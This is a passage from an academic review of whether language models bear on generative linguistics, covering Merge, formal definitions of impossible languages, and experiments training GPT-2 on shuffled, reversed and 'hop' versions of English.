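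One attempt at such a consequence revives Sideward Merge, which the 2023 paper discarded. In *Extension Condition "Violations" and Merge Optimality Constraints*, Marcolli, Larson and Huijbregts (2025) treat the Extension Condition, which requires Merge to add material only at the top of a tree, as part of the algebra, so no derivation can violate it. They treat economy as a soft constraint that a derivation may violate with a penalty. In her slides on this work, *The Extension Condition and Merge Optimality*, Marcolli proposes that the size of the penalty predicts how often the phenomenon occurs.

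The three applied this to four kinds of movement that seem to add material lower down in the tree. They calculated the price of deriving each kind with Sideward Merge, and the order from cheapest to dearest was:

1. a head moves to a head, as when "will" moves in a question;
2. a head attaches to a phrase, as some affixes and unstressed pronouns do;
3. a phrase moves to a head, as they analyse verbs with particles such as "up";
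4. a phrase moves to a phrase, as when several question words gather at the front of a clause.

Of the four phenomena, only head movement has a penalty that stays small however large the trees are. The paper concludes that Sideward Merge best explains head movement, and it gives derivations without Sideward Merge for the other three. According to the paper, the ranking matches the linguistic evidence.

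The calculation is real, but it is a weak test, because once the penalized constructions have another derivation, the penalty no longer predicts that they should be rare. The Extension Condition is also hard to refute, since the three argue that any construction that appears to break it should have an equivalent derivation that doesn't. This analysis also puts head movement inside syntax, unlike Ginsburg's program.

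### Merge as an operation on waves

Another indirect way to test Merge is through the brain. Neuroscientists have found that brain rhythms synchronize with the structure of speech, and *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* contains a proof that such signals could carry syntactic trees.

Suppose each word has its own function, such as a wave that varies over time. The task is to assign a function to every tree so that different trees get different functions and one fixed operation turns the functions of two trees into the function of their combination.

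Adding the waves does not work, because a sum does not depend on grouping. {Alice, {scolds, Bill}} and {{Alice, scolds}, Bill} would get the same function. A weighted average λf + (1 − λ)g does depend on grouping, but unless the weights are equal it also depends on the order of f and g, and Merge is unordered. With equal weights, {{a, b}, {c, d}} and {{a, c}, {b, d}} get the same function, the sum of a quarter of each word's wave.

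Marcolli and Berwick therefore let the operation choose the weights:

$$\Gamma(f, g) = \min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\left[\lambda f + (1-\lambda)\, g - c\, S(\lambda, 1-\lambda)\right]$$

Here c is a fixed positive number and S is the second Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. Swapping f and g only swaps λ and 1 − λ, which leaves S unchanged, so the order no longer matters, though the grouping still does. Most of the paper's mathematics is a proof that one can recover the original tree from the result. In a simpler special case, Merge synchronises the phases of waves with different frequencies.

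Marcolli and Berwick prove that a continuous signal can carry Merge's trees, but they stress that the brain need not work this way.

The proof shows even less about artificial networks. It assumes that the functions of the words are linearly independent, meaning that no word's function is a weighted sum of the others'. A language model usually has tens of thousands of word pieces and represents each with a few thousand numbers, so its vectors cannot all be independent. Marcolli and Berwick themselves contrast their assumption with word vectors that capture similarities of meaning. The proof also doesn't cover training, and a network that could represent Merge might never learn to. Showing that Merge can be encoded doesn't favour it over other operations either, since a suitable function space might encode those too.

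Chesi reports that he and his colleagues tried to build Merge into a small neural network. They changed its gates, which control what the network keeps and discards, to carry out a version of Merge, and trained it on speech of the kind children hear. On BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, the altered and unaltered networks both scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. Chesi found the altered network's answers more linguistically consistent, but scores at chance are no evidence that Merge helps a network learn English.

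### What the model implies about chatbots

Marcolli and colleagues reject claims that language models disprove generative linguistics. In their model, syntax builds trees, and the interface with meaning maps those trees to values in another space, such as a space of vectors. They treat a Transformer's attention scores as values of this kind, which reflect syntax. These scores determine how strongly each word affects the representation of another. Some syntactic relations may be detectable in the scores, and recovering the syntax from them is an inverse problem, like working out a cause from its effects.

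They conclude that language models and generative syntax are not intrinsically incompatible, although they think the models most likely compute differently from human brains. That is a fair answer to the claim that a fluent chatbot refutes Chomsky. But they do not say which relations a network must learn if the theory is right, so their view is compatible with a network whether or not its attention scores show any trace of Merge.

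## Can "impossible language" be defined formally?

To test whether a network learns impossible languages as easily as possible ones, an experimenter needs languages that are certainly impossible. Generative linguists define these as languages that no child could acquire in the normal way, which nobody can check directly. Linguists therefore rely on indirect criteria, such as whether any known language has a given pattern or whether a certain class of grammars can generate it. These criteria give conflicting answers even in simple cases.

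Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, use "impossible" differently, for any expression that breaks the rules of the language it belongs to. One of their examples is "John was craving a glass of water cold". English speakers reject this, but Italians ask for "acqua fredda", literally "water cold". A string can be ungrammatical in one language even though its pattern is ordinary in another, so such examples aren't evidence about which languages are possible.

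### Patterns that no known language has

The simplest criterion counts a pattern as impossible if nobody has found a language with it. Hardly anyone defends this as a definition, though much research follows it in practice. Attested patterns are possible, since people have acquired every attested language, but unattested patterns may be possible too. Until the late 1970s, linguists had no well-documented language whose basic order was object, verb, subject. Then Desmond Derbyshire described Hixkaryana, which a few hundred people speak in the Brazilian Amazon. Its speakers use the order "Bill scolds Alice" to say that Alice scolds Bill. If such communities had switched to Portuguese a century earlier, linguists might have thought this order impossible.

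People speak or sign about 7,000 languages today, a small share of all that have existed. Many of these languages also inherited their patterns from a common ancestor, and over a third belong to just two families, Niger-Congo and Austronesian. Suppose that a perfectly learnable pattern turns up in one language in 1,000. If all 7,000 languages were independent of one another, the chance that none of them has it would be

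$$0.999^{7000} \approx 0.0009$$

If they amount to only 400 independent cases, roughly the number of known families and isolated languages, the chance is $0.999^{400}$, or about two in three. Even 400 may be too high, because neighbouring families borrow from each other. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, likewise point out that the historical record depends on migration and contact as well as on what people can learn.

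Ease of use also affects which patterns languages have. In *Possible and Probable Languages* (2005), the linguist Frederick Newmeyer argued that a theory of grammar should describe which languages are possible, and that other factors mostly explain why some possible languages are more common than others. For example, languages that put the verb before its object usually put words like "in" before the noun phrase, while languages like Japanese put both after. Newmeyer favoured a processing explanation, in which consistent orders keep the main words of neighbouring phrases close together, so a listener can work out the structure sooner. A pattern that is hard enough to process might never appear, even though a child could learn it.

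The absence of counting rules is better evidence than the absence of one word order, because a counting rule could have appeared in the questions, negation, agreement or tense marking of any language, and linguists know of none. But the way languages change could also explain this absence. Verb endings often develop from separate words next to the verb that fused with it, and no common type of change would move an ending four words away from the verb.

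### Languages outside a class of grammars

Joshi's hypothesis that human languages are mildly context-sensitive gives a mathematical definition of an impossible language as one that no mildly context-sensitive grammar generates. Joshi offered this class as a limit on how much power human grammars need, so a language inside it might still be impossible. The limit rules out some languages, such as one whose sentences can have only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … words. It might also wrongly rule out Old Georgian, if that language really stacked its case endings without limit. It does not rule out reversed English or English with its words swapped in pairs, as Stabler's and Michaelis's results on Minimalist Grammars showed.

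The reason lies in the closure properties of the class, meaning the operations that never lead out of it. A language is k-multiple context-free if some grammar generates it whose categories never stand for more than k strings at once. Duncan, Elder and colleagues (2025), in *A substitution lemma for multiple context-free languages*, state the standard results. If L and L₁ are k-multiple context-free and R is regular, the following languages are k-multiple context-free as well:

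- the union of L and L₁;
- the strings that L and R share;
- the result of replacing every word of L by a fixed string, which may be empty (a homomorphism);
- all the strings that such a replacement would turn into sentences of L (an inverse homomorphism).

Kanazawa (2006), in *Abstract Families of Abstract Categorial Languages*, cites an older theorem that a family of languages is closed under homomorphism, inverse homomorphism and intersection with regular languages if and only if it is closed under finite transduction. A finite transducer, the kind of device in Michaelis's result, rewrites a string in one pass with a fixed amount of memory.

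A finite transducer can delay verb endings by four words. The table follows one through "Alice scolds the very old dog today".

| Reads | Writes | Remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | nothing |
| scolds | scold | "-s" is due after four words |
| the | the | "-s" is due after three words |
| very | very | "-s" is due after two words |
| old | old | "-s" is due after one word |
| dog | dog -s | nothing |
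| today | today | nothing |

If fewer than four words follow the verb, the transducer writes the ending last. If another verb with an ending appears before then, the transducer keeps a separate count for it, and it never needs more than four counts at once. A word like "barks" can be a verb or a plural noun, but the lexicon of an English grammar lists the two separately, so one can give every verb in the lexicon a label that the transducer reads and then drops. Therefore, if English is k-multiple context-free, English with its verb endings four words late is also k-multiple context-free, for the same k.

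Reversal needs a separate argument, because a finite transducer would have to remember the whole sentence before it could write the last word first. For context-free languages, *A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025) gives a short proof. One writes the right-hand side of every rule backwards, and the new grammar generates exactly the reversed strings. The same step works for multiple context-free grammars if one reverses each string in a rule separately. The two rules given earlier for "who Alice scolds" become:

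$$[v;\ \text{-wh}](t\,s,\ u) \leftarrow [d](s),\ [{=}d\ v;\ \text{-wh}](t,\ u)$$

$$[c](t\,u) \leftarrow [\text{+wh}\ c;\ \text{-wh}](t,\ u)$$

If s is "Alice", t is "scolds" and u is "who", the new rules generate "scolds Alice who". Each variable still appears only once on the left, so the result is a proper grammar with the same k.

The class of multiple context-free languages is also closed under more drastic changes. In a version of English whose speakers may cut any sentence into three pieces, wherever they like, and say the pieces in any order, "Alice scolds the very old dog" could become "very old dog scolds the Alice". *Permutation closure for multiple context-free languages* (2025), by the same four mathematicians, proves that cutting the sentences of a k-multiple context-free language into N pieces and reordering them gives a (k + N + 3)-multiple context-free language. With three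 pieces, the result is (k + 6)-multiple context-free, so this scrambled English is in the class too.

Some theorists already consider the class too large because it includes MIX, the language of all strings with equal numbers of a, b and c, in any order. Linguists do not expect a human language to behave like that. Multiple context-free grammars can generate MIX, while tree-adjoining grammars cannot, as *Type-logical grammars and formal languages* notes. But restricting the class to tree-adjoining grammars would not exclude the late endings. These grammars generate the same languages as linear indexed grammars, and Kanazawa lists the linear indexed languages, along with the regular and context-free languages, among the families with all these closure properties. Any family on that list that contains English also contains English with late endings.

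The grammar for late endings is unnatural, as a defender of string classes might object, because it needs categories such as "noun phrase with an ending due after its second word". But this objection is about the grammar's categories and no longer relies on the class of string languages. The defender would need a limit on categories, such as Graf's conjecture that a word's immediate surroundings determine its category.

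### Rules that count

Chomsky's examples from 1965 concern rules, and others have followed him in their definition, including Andrea Moro, a linguist and neuroscientist in Pavia who helped design the best-known experiments on invented languages. They call a language impossible if one of its rules refers to the position of a word in the string instead of to phrases. This definition directly rules out late endings.

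Chomsky ruled out a language that forms its questions by reversing its statements. That does not exclude reversed English, although researchers often treat the two cases alike. In reversed English every sentence runs backwards, so its speakers never have to reverse anything. They would use a grammar like the one above, with phrases and movement. Its basic order would be object, verb, subject, as in Hixkaryana, and it would put the equivalent of "in" last ("corner the in"), as Japanese does. Its strangest feature would be question words at the end of the clause ("scold Alice does who"), which linguists have reported for some sign languages but hardly ever for spoken ones.

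Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, cite two studies in which language models did about as well on reversed English as on normal English. They take this as a sign that the models do not distinguish possible from impossible languages. That inference requires reversed English to be impossible, and a ban on counting does not show that it is.

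Bolhuis and colleagues also write that children cannot acquire linguistic patterns based on linear order. Taken literally, this would make English impossible, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word ("a dog" but "an old dog"). In Serbo-Croatian, the short auxiliary "je" can follow the first word of a clause even when this splits a phrase such as "that man". Generative linguists assign these facts to externalisation, but children still have to learn them.

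A narrower wording, under which rules may refer to the next word or to the edge of a clause but may not count further, fits these cases and still excludes the late endings. However, the limit now depends on how far a rule can count, and only a theory of externalisation could explain why the limit is one word and not four.

One also can't apply the ban to a set of sentences, because a grammar that mentions only phrases can still encode counting in categories like the noun phrase above. To call a language impossible on these grounds, one must therefore show that every natural grammar for it uses counting, which again requires an account of which categories are natural.

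### Languages that break a universal

Theresa Biberauer, Anders Holmberg and Ian Roberts defend a much more specific proposed universal, the Final-over-Final Condition. Roberts also co-wrote Chomsky's New York Times essay. A head is the word that gives a phrase its category. Under the condition, a phrase with its head at the end cannot directly contain a phrase with its head at the beginning. This rules out the order "read the book will", where the auxiliary "will" follows its verb phrase but the verb "read" precedes its object.

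| Order | In English words | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary, verb, object | will read the book | English |
| Object, verb, auxiliary | the book read will | German subordinate clauses |
| Auxiliary, object, verb | will the book read | Some Swiss German subordinate clauses |
| Verb, object, auxiliary | read the book will | No undisputed case |

In the last row, "read the book" has its head first, but the larger phrase has its head, "will", last.

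Without a qualification, the condition would exclude German. In "das Buch lesen" ("the book read"), the verb follows its object, but the object begins with its article, which many syntacticians treat as the head of the phrase. Biberauer and her co-authors therefore apply the condition only within a single "extended projection", which is roughly a verb with its auxiliaries and complementisers, or a noun with its articles. Mandarin is a harder problem, because it puts the verb before the object but the question particle "ma" at the end of the clause. Defenders answer that such particles do not belong to the verb's extended projection. If their only reason for saying this is to save the condition, particles can no longer count as evidence against it.

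Linguists also disagree about why the order is missing. Some attribute its absence to the way syntax builds phrases, and others to the difficulty of processing such sentences. On the processing account, the order is only improbable, in Newmeyer's sense.

This definition differs from the others in how it treats reversal, which can produce a permitted or a forbidden language depending on the starting language. Reversed English puts its heads last almost everywhere, so it satisfies the condition. Reversing the Swiss German clause turns "will the book read" into "read book the will", the forbidden order. The next table shows what each definition implies about three test cases.

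| Definition of an impossible language | Reversed English | English with late endings | Verb, object, auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found one like it | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| No multiple context-free grammar generates it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| It has a rule that counts words | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| It breaks the Final-over-Final Condition | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
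| No child could acquire it in the normal way | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Evidence from learners

Generative linguists mean the definition in the last row of the table, and some evidence from children bears on it. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children aged three to five to turn sentences such as "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" into questions. The children made various mistakes, but they did not move the first "is", which would have produced "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This is good evidence that children prefer rules based on structure. It does not show what they would do if everyone around them used a counting rule, and no ethical experiment could test this.

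In *Impossible Languages* (2016), Moro compares an impossible language to an animal that would violate the laws of physics, and looks for similar laws that constrain language. In *Embodied syntax* (2023), he places these laws in the brain and argues that its neurobiological architecture determines which languages are impossible. His evidence comes from two experiments with adults.

In one, Tettamanti, Alkadhi and colleagues (2002), in *Neural correlates for the acquisition of natural language syntax*, scanned 14 people while they learned new rules. Tettamanti and Weniger (2003), in *The acquisition of natural language syntax*, describe the design in detail. The participants were Italians with no other native language. They read sentences with Italian endings and function words but invented nouns and verbs, so the meaning could not help them. Each sentence followed one of four rules:

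| Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | The article comes right after its noun |
| Grammatical | The auxiliary comes right after its main verb |
| Non-grammatical | The article comes right after the second word of the sentence |
| Non-grammatical | The auxiliary comes right after the third word of the sentence |

Nobody told the participants the rules. In each run they alternated between reading eight sentences that followed the rule and judging eight more, and they did the same with ordinary Italian word order for comparison. Each person saw 512 sentences.

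The participants learned both kinds of rule. At first they were slower and less accurate than with ordinary Italian, but by the last block the differences were no longer significant. Their performance also did not differ significantly between the grammatical and non-grammatical rules, either in reaction time during learning (p = 0.56) or in accuracy when judging (p = 0.10). With 14 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

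The brain scans did differ between the two kinds of rule. Broca's area, a region at the front of the left hemisphere that is important for grammar, was more active with the grammatical rules, and its activity rose more as learning went on. People who applied those rules more accurately also showed more activity there. The non-grammatical rules produced more activity in parts of the right hemisphere. Both kinds of rule activated the same network on both sides of the brain.

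Musso, Moro and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2003, in *Broca's area and the language instinct*. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, and invented rules that used the same words. One invented rule put the negative word after a fixed number of words, and another formed questions by reversing the statement's word order. Activity in Broca's area increased as the participants learned the real rules of either language, but not as they learned the invented ones.

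Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that Musso's participants learned the invented version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. They doubt that humans learn only possible languages, so they see no reason to require this of a network. Moro's side can accept this result but reject the conclusion, because Chomsky allowed in 1965 that people might master such a system as a puzzle. *Syntax Acquisition in Healthy Adults and Post-Stroke Individuals* supports that reading with earlier work in which healthy adults could learn rules with no basis in Universal Grammar, but a savant with an exceptional gift for languages could not.

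The contrast therefore rests entirely on the scans, which are suggestive at best. Tettamanti and his co-authors compared the two kinds of rule directly with a method that supports conclusions only about the 14 people they studied. For changes over time they used a method that does generalise, but they set a lenient threshold and did not correct for comparing many places in the brain. The two kinds of rule also differ in more than their status in Universal Grammar, because the grammatical rules join neighbouring words while the others require keeping track of a position. Tettamanti and Weniger accept that the network they found may serve any task that requires hierarchical processing. Bolhuis and colleagues describe both studies as finding selective inhibition of the network that includes Broca's area, but Tettamanti and Weniger report greater activity for the grammatical rules, which is a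 weaker finding.

Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023), in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, argue that language models have no equivalent of the languages that are impossible for humans, and so are unsuitable as models of the human language faculty. If "impossible" is defined as failing to engage certain tissue in the human brain, no experiment on a network could count against their argument. Such a definition would also classify only the few rules that researchers have tested in a scanner, and only for adults who already have a first language.

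### Letting language models decide the unclear cases

Kallini and Potts propose to use language models to extend this thin evidence. Their programme has four phases:

1. Collect clear cases. Every attested language counts as possible. Clear impossible languages include ones with no predictable structure and the invented ones that linguists such as Moro have proposed.
2. Train language models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages and compare the results.
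3. Study the models' inductive biases, and state explicit linking hypotheses about the corresponding biases in people.
4. Change the design of the models so that they separate the clear cases better, then return to phase 2.

One change they suggest for phase 4 is to reduce the models' memory. Many present models have, in effect, perfect access to a long stretch of earlier text. With less memory, they might favour dependencies between nearby words more strongly, as human languages do. Once a model separates clearly possible languages from clearly impossible ones well, its behaviour could serve as evidence about a language whose status is unknown.

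This is less circular than it sounds. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky proposed that linguists build the simplest grammar that covers the clear sentences and excludes the clear non-sentences, then "let the grammar itself decide" the cases in between. Similarly, a thermometer maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water and trusts the scale between them.

The comparison fails for the clear non-sentences. Speakers reject "Alice scold Bill" whatever theory a linguist holds, but nobody observes that a language is impossible. A language with its words in random order is a safe example only because it has almost no grammar to learn, and Bolhuis and colleagues, following Bowers, deny that it is a language. The informative negative examples, such as late endings, come from the theory that the networks are supposed to test. If researchers redesign a network until it learns late endings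 poorly, that result is no longer evidence that late endings are impossible. Testing the redesigned network would be informative only on a language that played no part in the redesign, such as one that breaks the Final-over-Final Condition. Even then, researchers would need separate evidence from people to know whether the result was right.

Many networks could also separate a short list of clear cases correctly. One might do so because it has a poor memory for distant words, and another because it builds trees. They would agree on late endings but might disagree on a structure-based rule that links distant words, a kind of rule common in human languages. Network size may matter as well. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain how large models master impossible languages, so researchers using small and large models could sort the same languages differently.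 The linking hypotheses in phase 3 would have to specify which network resembles a child, and in what respect.

Kallini and Potts also note that how well a language model has learned a language is a matter of degree. One could set a threshold for success, but they would prefer to treat human learning as a matter of degree too. Similarly, *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) arranges its perturbed versions of English on an "impossibility continuum". A scale of difficulty has no point at which hard becomes impossible, so an experiment on such a scale can test only the weaker claim that languages linguists call impossible are harder to learn than matched possible ones.

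## Do networks find altered versions of real languages harder to learn?

*Mission*, by Kallini and her co-authors, reports the best-known experiment on this question. They used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI designed in 2019. It has about 120 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Most later researchers used it too, to keep their results comparable, so nearly all the evidence concerns small models.

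### Fifteen versions of English

The training text was BabyLM, about 100 million words chosen to approximate the amount of English available to a child. Kallini and her co-authors made fifteen versions of it, including three controls. They trained five networks on each version, each starting from different random weights, and repeatedly measured each network's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences of its own language.

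They altered the text in three ways:

- **Shuffles** change the order within a sentence. The control is ordinary English.
- **Reversals** insert a marker at a random point, then run either the whole sentence or the part after the marker backwards. The control has the marker but no reversal.
- **Hops** remove the ending of each third-person present-tense verb and put a marker, S for singular or P for plural, four words later. The name of this language is WordHop. A variant counts four tokens, the word pieces into which GPT-2 divides its text. In the control, NoHop, the marker comes directly after the verb.

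In each group, the networks trained on the control had the lowest perplexity. *Mission* plots these results as curves. Jia and colleagues later measured GPT-2's perplexity on most of the same alterations, using about 10 million words of BabyLM, and reported the numbers. The last column compares each language with its own control, which had a perplexity of 23.24 for the shuffles, 21.00 for the reversals and 24.26 for the hops.

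| Alteration | "Alice scolds the very old dog today" becomes | Perplexity | Above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other word first, then the rest | Alice the old today scolds very dog | 30.28 | 30% |
| Fixed shuffle, with one random order for each sentence length | dog Alice very today the scolds old | 36.79 | 58% |
| Random shuffle, with a new order for every sentence | any order | 42.73 | 84% |
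| Full reversal | today dog old very the scolds Alice | 21.24 | 1% |
| Reversal from a random point | Alice scolds the today dog old very | 23.08 | 10% |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | Alice scold the very old dog S today | 26.22 | 8% |
| Marker four words after the verb | the same, unless GPT-2 splits a word | 32.14 | 32% |

The two studies got different results on some details. In *Mission*, partial reversal was slightly easier than full reversal, and the hop languages differed very little from their control.

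Since a marker is only one token in a sentence, Kallini and her co-authors also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. It was lowest in NoHop, higher when the marker came four tokens after the verb, and highest when it came four words after. The networks learned to expect the marker in the right place in all three languages, but less confidently when they had to count. They counted tokens better than words, which is not surprising, since they process text as tokens.

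In a third experiment, Kallini and her co-authors ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now predicted P instead of S. In all three languages, the information about number stayed at the subject for about the first three of the network's twelve layers, then moved to the last word before the marker. NoHop networks reached nearly 100 per cent on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than networks trained on the other two languages. These results explain how the networks carry the subject's number to the marker, but not how they count.

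### Counting or just distance?

The hop languages matter most for linguistic theory, since counting rules are the standard example of what human languages lack. Hunter argues that comparing WordHop with NoHop doesn't test the theory's claim. Generative linguists say that when human languages link distant words, they do so by structure and never by counting. They do not say that a rule linking distant words is harder than a rule linking neighbours. WordHop has a counting rule that works at a distance, while NoHop has a marker right next to the verb. A network that had difficulty only with distance would therefore do worse on WordHop, even if it could learn counting rules easily.

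English verbs follow rules based on structure. The verb agrees with the second word in "The gifts from the man win" and with the third in "The man's gift wins". But WordHop and NoHop both keep these rules from English, so the rules can't explain why one is harder to learn than the other.

Hunter proposes two better comparisons. One keeps WordHop but compares it with a language that puts the marker at the end of the phrase after the verb, usually the verb's object.

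| Counting (WordHop) | Structure |
|---|---|
| Alice scold the dog in public S | Alice scold the dog S in public |
| Alice scold him in a very S loud voice | Alice scold him S in a very loud voice |
| Alice scold the dog that is S barking | Alice scold the dog that is barking S |

Building the rival language requires deciding which phrase belongs with the verb, and syntacticians disagree about cases like "look up the number" and "behave well". Hunter also notes that the place of an English verb ending already depends, through structure, on where "will" would stand. WordHop adds a counting step to this structural one, while the rival adds a second structural step. If two structural steps can always combine into one, the rival is no more complicated than NoHop, and the comparison has the same flaw as before. Whether they can combine depends on the theory of syntax.

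The surprisal of the marker would also be a misleading measure here. After "Alice scold the dog", even a perfect learner of the rival language cannot tell whether the marker or "that is barking" comes next. In WordHop, the marker is certain once four words have passed, so any learner would find it more predictable there. Experimenters would have to compare whole sentences instead, for instance with minimal pairs that differ only in the marker's position.

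Hunter's other comparison keeps NoHop and adds a counting language, in which the marker comes four words after the place where "will" would stand.

| Counting | Structure (NoHop) |
|---|---|
| Alice often scold the old S dog | Alice often scold S the old dog |
| Alice in fact scold him S | Alice in fact scold S him |
| Alice scold him in a S whisper | Alice scold S him in a whisper |

In NoHop, the marker always comes right after a verb, while in the counting language it can come after almost any word. This makes the marker easier to predict in NoHop, for a reason that has little to do with structure.

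In December 2025 Kallini and Potts welcomed Hunter's pairs and asked which networks would learn the difference between them, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. Researchers who repeated the counting test kept the old kind of control. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared a marker three words after every verb with one directly after it, in nine languages. They had used the same design with Roni Katzir for English, Italian and Russian, in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). Jia and her co-authors used the controls from *Mission*. These experiments can show whether a marker is harder for a network to learn when it is further from the verb, but not whether the network is biased against counting.

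### Shuffled sentences

Bowers and Mitchell reject the shuffled languages as evidence against Chomsky. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. A fixed shuffle, with a different order for each sentence length, amounts to many languages, which are harder to learn than one on any theory. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learning method that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. Finding a language that a network learns badly, they argue, therefore only confirms a theorem. In their view, the evidence that matters is that networks easily learn some impossible languages, which a good model of human learners would not learn.

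The way perplexity works supports them on the random shuffle. In the earlier example, the three words of "Alice scolds Bill" had surprisals of 6, 8 and 4 bits, 18 in all. Suppose everyone said their sentences backwards. A perfect learner of this language would give "Bill scolds Alice" the probability that "Alice scolds Bill" has in English. The total would still be 18 bits, though it might be divided differently among the words. The same holds for any alteration that can be undone, but a random shuffle can't be. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them can add as many as 22 bits that no learner could predict. GPT-2's high perplexity on the random shuffle is therefore no evidence about its inductive bias.

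A fixed shuffle of English can be undone. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anything Goes?* that a learner as indiscriminate as the one Chomsky describes should therefore learn shuffled English as well as ordinary English, and GPT-2 does not. Bowers and Mitchell reply that shuffled English is simply more complex, which seems right. But accepting this means giving up the literal claim in Chomsky's essay that these programs have no limit on what they can learn, and keeping only the claim that their limits differ from ours.

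Their objection also doesn't apply to every shuffle. Moving every other word to the front follows one rule for sentences of every length and loses no information, yet GPT-2's perplexity was still 30 per cent above the control in Jia and colleagues' figures. So this small network does have some bias against English with its neighbouring words separated. This doesn't establish whether people have the same bias.

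*Mission* ranks its altered languages from less to more impossible. Leivada and colleagues call this ranking arbitrary because the paper doesn't explain what makes one language more impossible than another. If no language has either of two structures, neither structure can be more unattested than the other. The objection is fair, but a comparison between one altered language and its control doesn't depend on the ranking.

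#### Beyond English

Yang and colleagues tested whether the results hold for other languages. They trained GPT-2 small on twelve languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. The English part had about ten million words. In eleven of the languages, the real version had lower perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference was not significant. Some gaps shrank as training went on, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

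Perplexity no longer cleanly separated real from altered versions when compared across languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. A classifier that used perplexity to tell real from altered languages scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

Ziv and colleagues came to a more negative conclusion after testing nine languages with six alterations each. For each language they trained GPT-2 on 90 million words of Wikipedia. On average over training, the real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Many of the learning curves almost coincided. Every version of Russian and Italian was harder than any version of the other seven languages.

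The alterations behind the total of 28 differed widely in their effects. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, while full reversal and swapping the first and third words of each sentence each made only two harder. The other three alterations account for the remaining 16 successes out of 27. Swapping the first and third words leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so one would expect a near-tie, and including it pulls the total towards chance. The near-ties may also partly reflect luck, because the computing time reported in the paper corresponds to one training run for each version of each language, whereas Kallini and her co-authors made five.

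Still, Ziv and colleagues saw much smaller effects from shuffling than the other groups did, and nobody has established why. One possible reason is that they divided the text at spaces, so their shuffles kept words whole. Yang and her co-authors shuffled tokens, which can be parts of words. So did *Mission*, where GPT-2 divides "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and a shuffle scatters these pieces across the sentence. Some of the difficulty in those two studies may therefore come from splitting up words rather than from disrupting syntax. The groups also used different texts and training settings. Ziv and his co-authors concede that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a measure meant to explain human languages should not be so sensitive to them.

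#### Is it distance that makes shuffles hard?

Kallini and her co-authors suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling moves such words apart. But it changes much else too, so McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built simple artificial languages that differ from their controls mainly in distance. They call a language k-antilocal if the last k symbols tell a learner nothing about the next one:

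$$I(W; C_n) = 0 \quad \text{for all } n \le k$$

Here W is the next symbol, $C_n$ is the n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

The 2-antilocal language interleaves three separately generated sequences, taking one item from each in turn. ABC, DEF and GHI become ADGBEHCFI, where each letter depends on letters three or more places back. The control joins the same sequences end to end, as ABCDEFGHI, so the two languages contain the same information. Unlike a fixed shuffle, the interleaved language follows one simple rule, so it avoids the objection about many languages at once.

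GPT-2 small learned all of these languages for every k from 1 to 8, with a final loss (average surprisal) within one per cent of the best possible value. But it learned the antilocal languages more slowly than their controls, and the delay generally grew with k. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word, learned both kinds equally easily. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from predicting words in order, as people also do when they listen, but they note that the two models differ in other ways.

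So GPT-2 learns long dependencies more slowly than short ones, but it does learn them, at least in languages with six symbols. Distance may not be why shuffled English still has a higher perplexity than English at the end of training. McInnerney and colleagues point out that short dependencies are much more common than long ones in real text, so a network trains less on the long ones.

### Sentences run backwards

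Full reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other, and most studies found that it makes little difference. In Jia and colleagues' figures, GPT-2's perplexity rose by only one per cent. Ziv and colleagues found no preference for the real language in seven of nine cases. Bowers and Mitchell cite a 2024 study in which language models did equally well on scientific text run forwards and backwards. But in the twelve languages that Yang and colleagues tested, real text had lower perplexity than reversed text.

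*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small reached a loss of 0.83 on ordinary text, 1.81 on reversed text, and 1.63 on text with a negation rule based on odd and even numbers. Each condition had only one training run, and the gap for reversal is much larger than in the other studies, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

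Bowers and Mitchell argue that networks are poor models of people because they learn reversed languages easily. But reversed English may be a possible language, as the previous section explained. Reversal from a random point is better evidence for their view, because no known language does anything like it and a speaker would have to start reversing in the middle of a phrase. Mitchell and Bowers tried a version of it in 2020 on recurrent networks, an older type, which could still make verbs agree with their subjects. In *Mission*, GPT-2 learned this language nearly as easily as its control. Jia and her co-authors found a gap of 10 per cent, smaller than for any shuffle they measured.

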